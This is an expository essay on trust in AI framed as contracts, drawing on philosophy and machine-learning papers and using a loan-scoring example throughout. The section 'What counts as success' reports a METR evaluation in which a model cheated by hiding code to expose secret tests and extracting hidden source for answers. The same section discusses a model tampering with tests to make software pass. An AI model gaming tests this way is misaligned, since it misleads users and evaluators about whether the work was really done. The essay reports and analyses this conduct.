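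Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch because he is a bad judge of quantities, and you eat what he leaves. You rely on him for lunch but don't trust him for it, since he never committed to feeding you. But suppose you enjoy eating together, he describes his plans for tomorrow's lunch, and you tell him you're looking forward to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hawley thought you could then reasonably feel betrayed if he forgot the food. In another of her examples, two armed strangers meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows there are no rules. One may be able to predict whether the other will shoot, but neither trust nor distrust is appropriate, because nobody there has promised not to shoot.

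Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, uses the name "contractual trust" for trusting someone to perform an action, rather than trusting them in general. He also gives a counterexample to Hawley's definition of distrust. Hilary knows that an online shop has promised to deliver by Christmas and has kept such promises before, but she buys her present from a local shop because she likes to support local companies. She believes the online shop has made a commitment and doesn't rely on it to deliver, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts it, which is plainly wrong. Tallant therefore adds that distrust requires reservations about whether the other party will deliver. A person can also trust without relying, as long as she believes she could rely on the other party if needed. The revised definition fits the officer who trusts the credit score but has to send every large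 loan to a committee.

Tallant's later paper, *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (2022), drops commitment from the definition of trust altogether. In its example, Elizabeth orders food for a work dinner that could affect her promotion, and then a friend tells her that the delivery company is sincere but hopelessly late. She still believes that the company is committed to delivering on time, and she still relies on it because she has no time to change her plans. She therefore trusts it by both Hawley's definition and the repaired one, but she obviously doesn't trust it any more. Tallant instead proposes that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they ought to do it and that they would do it if you called on them.

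Tallant remarked in 2017 that nobody believes a bookshelf has a commitment to hold books, and a credit-scoring model has no more of a commitment than the shelf. Jacovi and colleagues hold that all trust in AI is trust in a contract, but they place the obligation on the developer instead of the system. They favor the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer owes the user something. On this view, "I trust this system" is incomplete until someone adds what the system is supposed to do.

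This avoids asking software to make promises, but it gives up Hawley's way of deciding which expectations count. She can explain why you have no claim to your colleague's leftovers, even if you regularly get them. If a contract is whatever a user expects, you would have a contract for the leftovers once you came to expect them, and an officer would have one for anything they happened to hope for from a credit score.

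Jacovi and colleagues partly make up for this by insisting that the contract must be explicit. This seems inconsistent with their definition, which allows unstated contracts. The most sensible reading is that people do trust systems to keep unwritten contracts, but nobody can determine whether that trust is justified until the contract is written down. Jacovi and colleagues also ask developers to state which contracts their models maintain, because users may otherwise assume one that the developer never meant to keep.

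Even trusting a model to be correct can mean different things. Jacovi and colleagues compare two models that are each right half of the time. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other makes them in a pattern that an explanation can reveal. Imagine a credit score that is right about nearly all salaried applicants and wrong about nearly all self-employed ones. A loan officer who knows this can use the score for the salaried half of her customers, but one who doesn't will do no better than by flipping a coin. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its mistakes. This is too strong, because an officer with no idea which scores are wrong can still sensibly lend if 98 of every 100 high scorers repay. But the example shows that two people can see the same accuracy figure and have good reason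 to trust the system for different things.

### A contract in mathematical form

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives the most precise definition of a contract. He treats an AI system as a function *f* that turns input data into output data. A contract has three parts:

*C* = (*D*, {*T*₁, …, *Tₙ*}, *S*).

*D* is a distribution of data, meaning the kinds of cases people will use the system on and how common each kind is. Each *T* is a task, which for Shen is a calculation that runs the system on data and measures something about its behaviour, such as its accuracy or memory use. *S* is a success test that gives 1 if the measurements are good enough and 0 if they aren't.

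For the loan officer, *D* could be the applications her branch will receive next year. One task could be to calculate the share of applicants above a certain score who repay in full, and *S* could be 1 if that share is at least 95 per cent.

Shen then defines how trustworthy the system is with respect to the contract as

Pr(*S* = 1 | *B*),

the probability that the system will pass the success test, given the available evidence *B* about its behaviour. Suppose the officer starts with no view of the repayment rate and then sees the results of 500 similar loans. If borrowers repaid 485 of them, or 97 per cent, she can be about 98 per cent confident that the true rate is at least 95 per cent. If they repaid 475, which is exactly 95 per cent, her confidence should be slightly below one half.

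This probability concerns whether the system as a whole meets its standard, while Coleman's *p* concerns a single applicant. Shen's score also depends on evidence, so two people who have seen different records can give the same system different scores. In the objective sense of trustworthiness, the system either can meet the standard or can't, and the score is someone's confidence that it can.

The evidence may also come from somewhere other than where the system will be used. An officer with her own branch's repayment records can estimate the result directly, but one with only the vendor's results from other cities has to infer it. Shen describes early medical models whose developers trained them on data from one hospital and wrongly concluded that they would work well at another, when the evidence supported a claim only about the first.

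Writing the contract in this form makes it easier to see what is missing. For example, "I trust the score to pick good borrowers" leaves out which applicants the officer means, how she would measure a good borrower, and how many bad ones she would accept.

### Partial contracts

One could call such a contract partial, though "partial contract" is not an established term. It can mean that the contract covers only some of what the user expects or only some of the conditions of use, or that the system keeps the contract only to some degree. If a vendor promises that 95 per cent of high scorers will repay and 93 per cent do, the system falls short of its contract. A vendor that has promised nothing about business loans has left a gap in the contract, and making the score more accurate on household loans will not close it. It is clearer to use "partial" for the gap and to give the shortfall as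 a number.

A system can keep a contract that covers only part of its task and still do the task badly. *A Dempster-Shafer approach to trustworthy AI* (Fidon, Aertsen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software that outlines the heart on chest scans. Its contract is that the heart is always on the left side of the body. The software could obey this rule every time and still draw the outline badly. The rule also doesn't apply to people with dextrocardia, whose hearts are on the right.

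### 95 per cent of whom?

Suppose the bank and the vendor agree that 95 per cent of approved applicants will repay. In the first year the bank lends to 1,000 people, who belong to two groups. As before, a repaid loan earns 1,000 and a default costs 10,000.

| Group | Loans | Repaid | Repayment rate | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 864 | 96% | +504,000 |
| Smaller group | 100 | 86 | 86% | −54,000 |
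| Both | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | +450,000 |

The system has met its contract exactly. But the smaller group's repayment rate is below the 91 per cent at which lending becomes profitable, and the bank loses an average of 540 on each loan to that group. It would have earned 54,000 more by lending only to the larger group. An officer whose branch mostly serves the smaller group would lose money on most days by following the score.

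The figures give the bank good reason to investigate, but they don't establish what is wrong with the score or prove that lending to the smaller group loses money in the long run. With only a hundred loans, the bank would see 14 or more defaults about 7 per cent of the time even if the group's true repayment rate were exactly at the break-even point.

With these repayment rates, the overall figure reaches 95 per cent only if the smaller group receives no more than a tenth of the loans, a condition the contract also depends on but does not state. If the group's share rose to three tenths, the overall rate would fall to 93 per cent and the system would break its contract even though the system itself had not changed. Jacovi and colleagues treat the context of use as part of the contract, which here would mean specifying the mix of applicants.

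A contract can also be vague about how much failure counts as a breach. Fidon and colleagues consider a system trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain the contract in all situations within its scope. This standard suits a rule such as "never approve an applicant who is under 18", where a single failure is a breach. No credit score could meet it if the contract were "every high scorer will repay". That contract therefore has to state how much failure is tolerated and the number of loans over which the bank will measure it. Otherwise, the vendor could call 949 repayments out of 1,000 a success and the bank could call it a breach.

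### Fairness measures that conflict

If the bank responded to the gap between the groups by adding that the score must be fair, the contract would become vaguer. Jacovi and colleagues list three formal measures of fairness (individual fairness, demographic parity and equalised error rates). They say each represents a different aspect of fairness and no system can satisfy all of them. Shen says researchers have defined fairness in dozens of ways, some of which contradict each other.

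Even a perfect credit score would have this problem. Suppose that two groups have 100 applicants each, and that 80 people in one group and 60 in the other would repay. A lender using a perfect score would approve exactly these people. The error rate would be zero in both groups, but the approval rates would be 80 per cent and 60 per cent. This violates demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates.

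The bank could equalise the approval rates by lending to 20 people who will default, which would cost it 200,000, or by turning away 20 people who would have repaid, which would cost it 20,000 in forgone income. Either way, the score would now make mistakes in one group and none in the other. Better data or engineering would not help, because the score was already perfect. Until someone chooses a measure, two auditors can disagree about whether the score is fair, and each will be right by the measure they used.

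### What counts as success

Even when people agree on the cases and the tasks, a disagreement about the success test can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published an evaluation that tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

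The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would expose the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
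|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although they come from the same model and the same test runs. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR still judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions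 as a result.

The same ambiguity affects anyone who uses such a model for programming. If a programmer asks it to make her software pass its tests, and it tampers with the tests, it has done what she asked but not what she wanted. METR thinks the exact wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so a vague request may be partly to blame, though nobody would excuse a human contractor for that reason.

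### Who promised what

A credit score usually reaches the officer through several people, each of whom may have promised something different. The vendor advertises that the score ranks applicants from safest to riskiest. The bank chooses a cut-off. The manager tells the officer that 95 per cent of applicants above the cut-off repay. If only 90 per cent do, the vendor can truthfully say that the ranking was right, and the bank can say that it never promised a figure. Jacovi and colleagues would call the officer's trust unwarranted if she had assumed a contract that the developer didn't consider itself bound by.

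The promise doesn't have to be made to the person who trusts. Tallant quotes another example of Hawley's, in which your daughter's friend promises her that he will stay until the end of a party and drive her home. You drink several glasses of wine, so you can't fetch her yourself. Hawley says you trust the friend to keep his promise, even though he made it to your daughter. Similarly, the officer can trust the score because of what the vendor promised the bank. A loan applicant could try to do the same, but he may find that the vendor promised the bank good repayment figures and nothing about treating him fairly.

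### From many contracts to trusting the system

People often say they trust a system without saying what for. Philosophers call this two-place trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them think it is less basic than Baier's three-place trust, which specifies what the trust concerns. Hawley thought that trusting someone in general means relying on them to fulfil whatever commitments they have. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton disagree. They compare trust to Antony's love for Cleopatra, which hardly anyone thinks must be explained as love for her wit, her looks and so on.

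They may be right about people, but for AI systems it is more plausible to start with particular contracts. Jacovi and colleagues say that "broad trust" in a system is built on many contracts, and they quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman on his word processor. Hoffman was sure it would handle simple documents, equally sure it would crash on long ones with many images, and wary of it after every upgrade. It would be odd to average these attitudes into a moderate level of trust.

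It is also hard to know when a list of contracts is complete. The European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI have seven requirements, each of which could supply contracts. Technical robustness alone includes resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. The chance of keeping every contract falls as the list grows. If a system has a 95 per cent chance of keeping each of ten contracts, and failures are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of keeping all ten. That chance would be higher if failures tended to occur together.

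Shen suggests combining the scores for separate contracts with an analysis of the possible consequences to decide how much of the work to leave to the system. He refers to a ten-level scale of automation that runs from human control to full independence. This is more useful than a single verdict. A bank could approve small household loans on the system's score alone, have an officer review larger ones, and ignore the score for business loans.

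Baier would probably have objected to listing what a system is trusted to do. *On the Risks of Resting Assured* quotes a 1994 passage in which she says that someone who makes a promise or contract assures you of specific actions, while someone who invites your trust assures you only that your welfare is in good hands. The paper rejects this contrast. For a credit score, specific behaviours are probably all that anyone can ask for. Baier's description better fits a person who asks a chatbot about a pain in his chest, because he wants to be in good hands and could not list in advance everything a good answer should contain.

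### Writing the contract down

Work on brain scans shows what explicit contracts can achieve. Under the European guidelines, an AI system should have a fallback plan in case of problems, but Fidon and colleagues knew of no published technical way to implement one. They built a fallback for software that divides MRI scans of fetal brains into eight types of tissue. Such software is usually accurate but sometimes makes errors that no radiologist would make, especially on scans from unfamiliar hospitals or of abnormal brains.

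Their system has an AI model, a fallback method and a fail-safe. For each tiny cube of the scan, the model estimates how likely it is to belong to each tissue type. The fallback method makes its own estimates by aligning the scan with atlases of brains that have known anatomy. It is less precise than the model but less prone to large errors. The fail-safe contains the contracts, such as the rule that white matter can't occur in a certain part of the brain. It uses the atlases to find where each tissue could be, adds a safety margin, and rules that tissue out everywhere else.

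Suppose the model gives a cube a 70 per cent chance of being cerebellum and a 30 per cent chance of being brainstem, but the cube is too far from where the cerebellum can be. The fail-safe sets the cerebellum figure to zero and rescales the rest, so the system labels the cube as brainstem. If the model had given cerebellum 100 per cent, there would be nothing left to rescale. Fidon and colleagues therefore always mix in a very small share of the fallback method's estimates, which decide the label in such cases. They also wrote a contract about brightness, which makes fluid or background more likely in very bright places but doesn't rule anything out.

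They had atlases only for normally developing brains and for spina bifida, so the anatomical contracts hold only for these two populations. But they also tested the system on other abnormalities, using 540 scans from 13 hospitals. On spina bifida scans from hospitals that had supplied no training data, adding the contracts to a leading AI model reduced a measure of large boundary errors from 4.5 to 2.8 millimetres and raised the overlap with human labels from 75.2 to 78.0 per cent.

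The results were more mixed for abnormalities outside the contracts. Boundary errors fell, but on scans from hospitals that had supplied training data, the overlap also fell slightly, from 83.6 to 83.3 per cent. On average, the system still did rather well on these abnormalities. But a doctor would have only these test results to go on for a patient with one of them, because the anatomical rules were not written for such brains.

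Shen would like people to express everything they expect of AI as a computable contract. When an expectation, such as acting ethically, is hard to express as a calculation, some researchers prefer to examine the system's reasoning, but Shen thinks they should try harder to express it. Developers can train a system directly on a computable contract. Anyone with access to the system can also repeat the test, so people who disagree about the results are at least arguing about the same thing.

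These advantages are real, but a computable contract can still be the wrong one. Shen warns that models tend to follow the letter rather than the spirit of what they are trained to do, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same when it searched for hidden tests. Precision also doesn't help the bank choose between fairness measures. Fidon and colleagues could write down where the cerebellum belongs because anatomists agree about it, but there is no similar agreement about who deserves a loan.

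### Leaving gaps and filling them

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield think that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete in the same way that contracts are. Economists have long observed that real contracts are nearly always incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, and some of what they do foresee is too expensive to describe or impossible to prove in court.

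Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, whose designers didn't think to mention a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, because law, custom and common sense supply terms that nobody put in her contract. They propose research on AI systems that can also fill such gaps.

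This is closer to how people trust each other, and it resembles Hawley's idea of unspoken commitments. It would also help the man with chest pain, who can't list what he needs. But someone then has to decide whose norms the system should use to fill the gap in the contract, and test whether it has learned them. Nearly everyone agrees about the vase, but whether a credit score may take an applicant's postcode into account is much more controversial. A simple credit score can't interpret norms, so the people around it have to. Laws against discrimination already fill part of the gap, regardless of what the vendor says about its product.

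Developers of general-purpose systems have started to publish the norms they want their models to follow. Since 2024, OpenAI has published a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains a few absolute prohibitions but relies mostly on explaining the values that Claude should weigh. A company that publishes such a document probably makes a commitment in Hawley's broad sense of the word, so users can identify who promised what.

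These companies' promises are less clear, because the documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In Shen's terms, documents of this kind cover the tasks at length but include little about the success test. They rarely specify how often a model may depart from them before the developer has broken its promise.

Users can combine precise contracts with norms. The bank could write precise terms for the failures that are expensive and easy to count, and leave the rest to law and custom. For instance, it could require that 95 per cent of all approved applicants repay, and at least 91 per cent in every group with 100 or more loans. The second requirement would have exposed the problem with the smaller group, though only after 14 defaults had cost the bank 140,000.

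## Two grounds for trust: the system's reasoning and its record

A bank that has specified exactly what it expects of a credit-scoring system still has to find out whether the system can meet those expectations. Its loan officer could look at how the system arrives at its scores, or at how accurate its past scores have been. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *intrinsic* if it comes from the system's reasoning and *extrinsic* if it comes from its behaviour. People also trust systems for reasons unrelated to either.

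### Warranted and unwarranted trust

Suppose the vendor redesigns the screen that shows the officer the scores. The new charts look professional and she trusts the system more, although the scores haven't changed. Good interfaces and good models often occur together, because a company with a large budget can pay for both, but a good interface doesn't make a model accurate. If the vendor made the scores less accurate and kept the charts, her trust would stay the same. Jacovi and colleagues call this kind of trust unwarranted. They cite a study by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

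Under one causal test, a person's trust in a model to keep a contract is warranted if a change in the model's capability to keep it, even a theoretical one, would change the person's trust. By this test, trust in an excellent model can be unwarranted. An officer who trusts an excellent score because of its charts won't lose money by doing so, but she would have trusted a terrible score with the same charts.

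Jacovi and colleagues turn the test into an experiment. The researcher measures people's trust, then actually changes the model, for example by damaging it or replacing it with one that is always right, and measures their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted.

This experiment would be hard to run with loans because defaults take time. If the vendor damaged the score on Monday, an officer who goes by repayment records would trust it just as much on Friday. A one-week experiment couldn't distinguish her from a colleague who likes the charts. The researcher would have to wait for the defaults or show both officers the new results.

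Many researchers use a simpler standard than the causal test. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) report in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that people often link "appropriate" trust to a match between a system's perceived and actual performance. The two standards can give different results. An officer who guesses from the charts that 95 per cent of high scorers repay may be right, but her trust is unwarranted. Her colleague, who studies the repayment records but always overestimates repayment by three points, has warranted trust that never quite matches the system's performance. The lucky guess is better for a decision today, but the colleague's trust is safer if the system might change, because the colleague would notice the change.

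### Trust from reasoning

A user gains intrinsic trust only if she understands how the model really reasons and already considers that kind of reasoning good for the task.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a complete, understandable model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of leaving jail or prison. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. A judge who believes that youth and a long criminal record are good predictors will recognise her own view in the model and trust it more, while a judge who thinks that a defendant's sex is a bad basis for a prediction will understand it equally well and trust it less.

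Some people don't know enough about a task to judge a system's reasoning. A hospital might decide who needs an operation with a small decision tree that asks three questions about blood values. A visitor with no medical training can follow every branch and predict the tree's recommendation for any patient, but she can't tell whether its thresholds are sensible. If someone swapped them for dangerous ones, she would trust the tree as much as before, so by the causal test her trust isn't warranted. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that a layman can't gain intrinsic trust in a model of a complex expert task, however simple the model is.

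This is slightly too strict, even by their own account, because they also allow very narrow expectations, such as that a model shouldn't base its decision on the number of commas in a text. Someone who knows no medicine can hold that expectation and reject a diagnostic model that counts commas, though not counting commas isn't enough to show that a model is good.

An explanation also has to address what the user cares about. An officer who wants to know whether postcodes affect the score learns little from being told that income matters most, even if that is true.

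The user's view of good reasoning may also be wrong. If the officer believes that neat handwriting is a sign of honesty, a model that rewards neat handwriting will look sensible to her. Jacovi and colleagues count an expectation as relevant only if it helps to uphold the contract, which rules out handwriting if it doesn't predict repayment. But the officer would need repayment data to find out whether it does.

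### Trust from a record

People also trust a doctor because she has a long history of correct diagnoses or graduated from a medical school with strict exams. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as trust in an *evaluation scheme*, the data, measures and procedure used to judge the system. Such trust requires both a trustworthy system and a trustworthy evaluation scheme, one that only a capable system could pass.

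The officer needs an evaluation because she can't check directly whether the system is trustworthy. So in practice she has to examine the evaluation scheme. Jacovi and colleagues discuss three kinds of evidence she might have.

An expert may have studied the system and recommended it. The officer then has to decide whether the expert is competent and independent of the vendor, which is a matter of trust between people. The expert's methods can still be faulty, and the officer is less likely to notice.

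Results from actual use are the most realistic evidence. But nobody chooses the cases, so they may not include the ones that worry the officer, and the correct answer may never become known. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. A score could therefore reject thousands of good applicants without those errors appearing in its record.

A test set is a collection of cases with known answers. Test sets are usually less realistic than actual use, but the tester can choose cases that bear on a particular contract. For example, if a model performs equally well on two large, convincingly chosen groups of people of different races, this supports trusting it not to discriminate by race.

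All evaluation on data depends on assumptions, which can fail in ordinary ways:

| Assumption | How it might fail for a credit score |
|---|---|
| The data are correct and represent the cases that the contract covers | Most borrowers in the data had salaries, but half of the branch's applicants are self-employed |
| Conditions have hardly changed since someone collected the data | Interest rates have doubled |
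| A good result on the chosen measure means that the system keeps its contract | The vendor counted a loan as repaid if the borrower was up to date after one year, but the loans run for five |

### What 300 trials without a failure can show

Suppose a system has gone through 300 trials without failing. If it fails with probability *q* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a run is

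(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰.

A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If a system does get through 300 trials without a failure, statisticians would say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. The rate could be zero, but 300 trials can't establish that. Reducing the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

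Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on what a failure costs. The bank makes money as long as fewer than one in eleven high scorers default, so 32 loans repaid in a row would give it 95 per cent confidence that lending to them is profitable. But a system that makes 100,000 payments a year without supervision could send 1,000 of them to the wrong place at a failure rate of 1 per cent.

The calculation holds only if future cases resemble the trials. If just 30 of the 300 borrowers were self-employed, the bank can conclude only that the default rate among the self-employed is probably below 9.5 per cent, which is slightly too high to guarantee a profit. If none of them were, the 300 repayments set no limit on that rate, and another 3,000 from salaried borrowers wouldn't either. The trials also might not be independent. If all 300 borrowers work for the same company, its bankruptcy could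 make most of them default at once.

### Where reasoning and record overlap

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate intrinsic trust with a doctor who cites respectable studies to justify her claims. They say her patient doesn't have to understand the studies, as long as he knows that they are respectable and support what she tells him. But to judge whether they're respectable, he probably relies on the reputation of the journals or of medical research in general, which is extrinsic evidence. He can see that she gives evidence for her claims, but he accepts the evidence itself on authority.

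Explanations of AI systems often need a track record too. Many models, known as *black boxes*, are too complicated for anyone to follow. Developers often try to explain a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that the second model may be just as opaque. If a doctor has no reason to believe a diagnosis, she has no obvious reason to believe a heat map of the image areas that supposedly led to it.

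Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. If the explanations agree with the model 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of them are wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

A model that imitates another can produce the same outputs for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The imitation used race, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which correlate with race, without using race itself.

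To find out whether an explanation method works, researchers have to test it on many cases, preferably including some where they already know how the model reached its answer. A user's trust in the explanation then depends on the method's record. Trust in the reasoning that language models write out also depends on a record, because researchers have to test its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer.

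People often need to know something about a system's reasoning to interpret its record. Rudin describes a neural network for reading x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images, which referred to the type of x-ray machine. This may have worked because staff use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. The network could have an excellent record in one hospital and do badly in another that uses portable machines differently. Someone deciding whether the second hospital resembles the first would be unlikely to think of comparing how they use these machines unless they knew the network relied on the word.

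### Is it enough to run the system?

Shen argues that people can evaluate trust in AI without looking inside the system at all. He describes a "ladder" of access to a model:

| Level | Access to the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not aware that it exists | An applicant who has never heard of the score |
| 1 | Aware of it, but with limited ability to run it | An officer who sees a score for each applicant |
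| 2 | Can run it at will, but not see inside | An analyst who can score any real or invented applicant |
| 3 | Can run it at will and see how it works | An analyst who can also see how the model calculates each score |

Shen argues that trusting a tool means trusting it to keep a contract, and that a contract concerns behaviour. A person at level 2 can measure the model's behaviour on any data and any task, so they can evaluate trust without level 3. This fits how people treat other technology. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients check their pulse after getting a pacemaker but gradually learn to trust it.

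He also argues that understanding a model is usually not enough. Programmers test complex code even after reading it carefully, and there are programs whose behaviour nobody can determine without running them. Medical regulators want trials of a new drug even if its developers have a convincing theory of how it works.

Shen is right that theory can't replace testing. His claim that level 2 is sufficient is weaker than it looks, and he concedes that it holds in principle but may take enormous effort in practice. An analyst who runs the credit score on a million invented applicants will learn their scores, but not whether they would repay. For that she needs data on real borrowers, and she can't get data on next year's borrowers from any level of access to the model. She also needs a precise contract to know what to measure.

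Rudin takes nearly the opposite view. She thinks that people who make high-stakes decisions should use *interpretable* models, whose form lets people understand them, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for structured data in which each variable has a clear meaning. On data from Broward County in Florida, her three rules about age and prior offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results led to much larger improvements, because the team could then find and correct problems in the data.

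Simple models have practical advantages as well. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries. A simple model is also easier to combine with other information. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A loan officer has the same problem if she hears that an applicant is about to lose his job but can't tell whether the score already reflects it.

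Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She thinks this could rule out commercial models for predicting crime and possibly for credit scoring. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

Rudin and Shen both distrust explanations added to a black box, and Shen quotes Rudin on the point. When Rudin compares the three rules with COMPAS, she is also comparing their records, and it would be strange to recommend the rules if they predicted badly. The two disagree mainly about how often a black box performs better. Shen says that it does in many important applications, and that when it does, it is the more trustworthy model. In 2018, Rudin had not yet encountered a high-stakes decision that needed a black box.

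For a credit score that uses ordinary financial data, Rudin has the better case. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires American lenders to identify the main reasons for refusing credit. Her argument is much less useful for the general-purpose language models of 2026. Nobody has built an interpretable model that can do the same work, so her rule wouldn't restrict them.

### Reliability without transparency

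The philosopher Juan Durán agrees with Shen that people can justifiably believe the output of a black box, but he doesn't think good test results are enough. His theory, *computational reliabilism*, is based on an older philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. *Grounds for trust* (2019), which he wrote with Nico Formanek, developed the theory for computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow.

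Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends reliabilism to machine learning. He counts an algorithm as reliable if it tends to produce true outputs in most cases, which is a claim about its general tendency as well as its past results. He sorts the evidence for reliability, which he calls "reliability indicators", into technical performance, the scientific knowledge and expertise that went into the algorithm, and scrutiny by scientists and other communities.

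Durán uses a notorious example to show why performance is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from more than 1,850 ID photos. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which Durán treats as an accuracy of about 95 per cent. As a check, they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. Durán thinks they still had no justification for judging from a face that someone was a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any established knowledge about crime.

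A defender of track records could reply that this record was bad. The photos may not have represented the wider population, and having a conviction is not the same as being a criminal, so the evaluation didn't meet the assumptions that Jacovi and colleagues list. This seems a better diagnosis than Durán's. If the network kept its accuracy in every country and under every legal system, it would be odd to insist that its results were no evidence at all. But what we know about crime is a very good reason to expect that it wouldn't stay accurate, so a result of 0.954 shouldn't impress anyone much.

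Durán's favourable example is BenevolentAI's software, which used a graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists later warned that the drug could harm some patients, especially those with weak immune systems, and the team largely accepted this. The debate made it clearer which patients the recommendation was reliable for. Reliability can also vary from place to place. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but that only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

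Durán presents reliability indicators as external to the algorithm, in contrast to transparency. But someone who knows that the software searches a graph of accepted biology knows something about how it reasons, even if she can't trace a particular answer. His account therefore probably mixes intrinsic and extrinsic evidence. It also gives little guidance when the evidence conflicts, and he admits that he can't fully say how much weight each indicator should get. If a credit score had an excellent record of predicting repayment but every independent expert criticised its design, the bank would have to work out for itself what to believe.

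*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another indicator, "complementarity", which usually means that a person and an AI system perform better together than either does alone. This is useful evidence for a bank whose officers work with the score, because a test of the score alone would miss what the officers contribute. But it can't be the only evidence. If 86 per cent of borrowers repay when officers choose them alone, 88 per cent when the score alone is used, and 90 per cent when officers and the score are combined, the bank has complementarity but still loses money.

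Durán and Jongsma hold that an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its result, but that she needs further reasons to act on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that believing a result and acting on it are hard to separate in medicine. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. If it is a black box, neither the doctor nor the patient can find out whether they share those assumptions.

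### When the future differs from the past

Véliz and colleagues also describe how a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. In their example, a toxic factory causes severe cancers in one postcode. An algorithm learns to diagnose a serious cancer whenever a patient from that postcode has an unclear scan, and it is usually right. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps diagnosing these patients in the same way, and some have operations they don't need. Their doctors may not notice, because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the mistake.

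The example shows that looking at the reasoning could be much quicker than studying behaviour. A doctor who knew that the algorithm used postcodes, and that the factory had closed, would have grounds for suspicion on the same day. The example doesn't show that a record can never be good enough, because randomised trials are also a way of studying behaviour.

Durán discusses a real case in which using a model could have changed the outcomes it predicted. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, but the data reflected differences in the care patients had received. If the asthmatic patients did well because doctors treated them more intensively, a hospital that sent them home based on the prediction would remove the care that had helped them. More testing on past patients wouldn't reveal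 the problem, because those patients had received that care. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the model's estimate of risk would probably be alarmed straight away.

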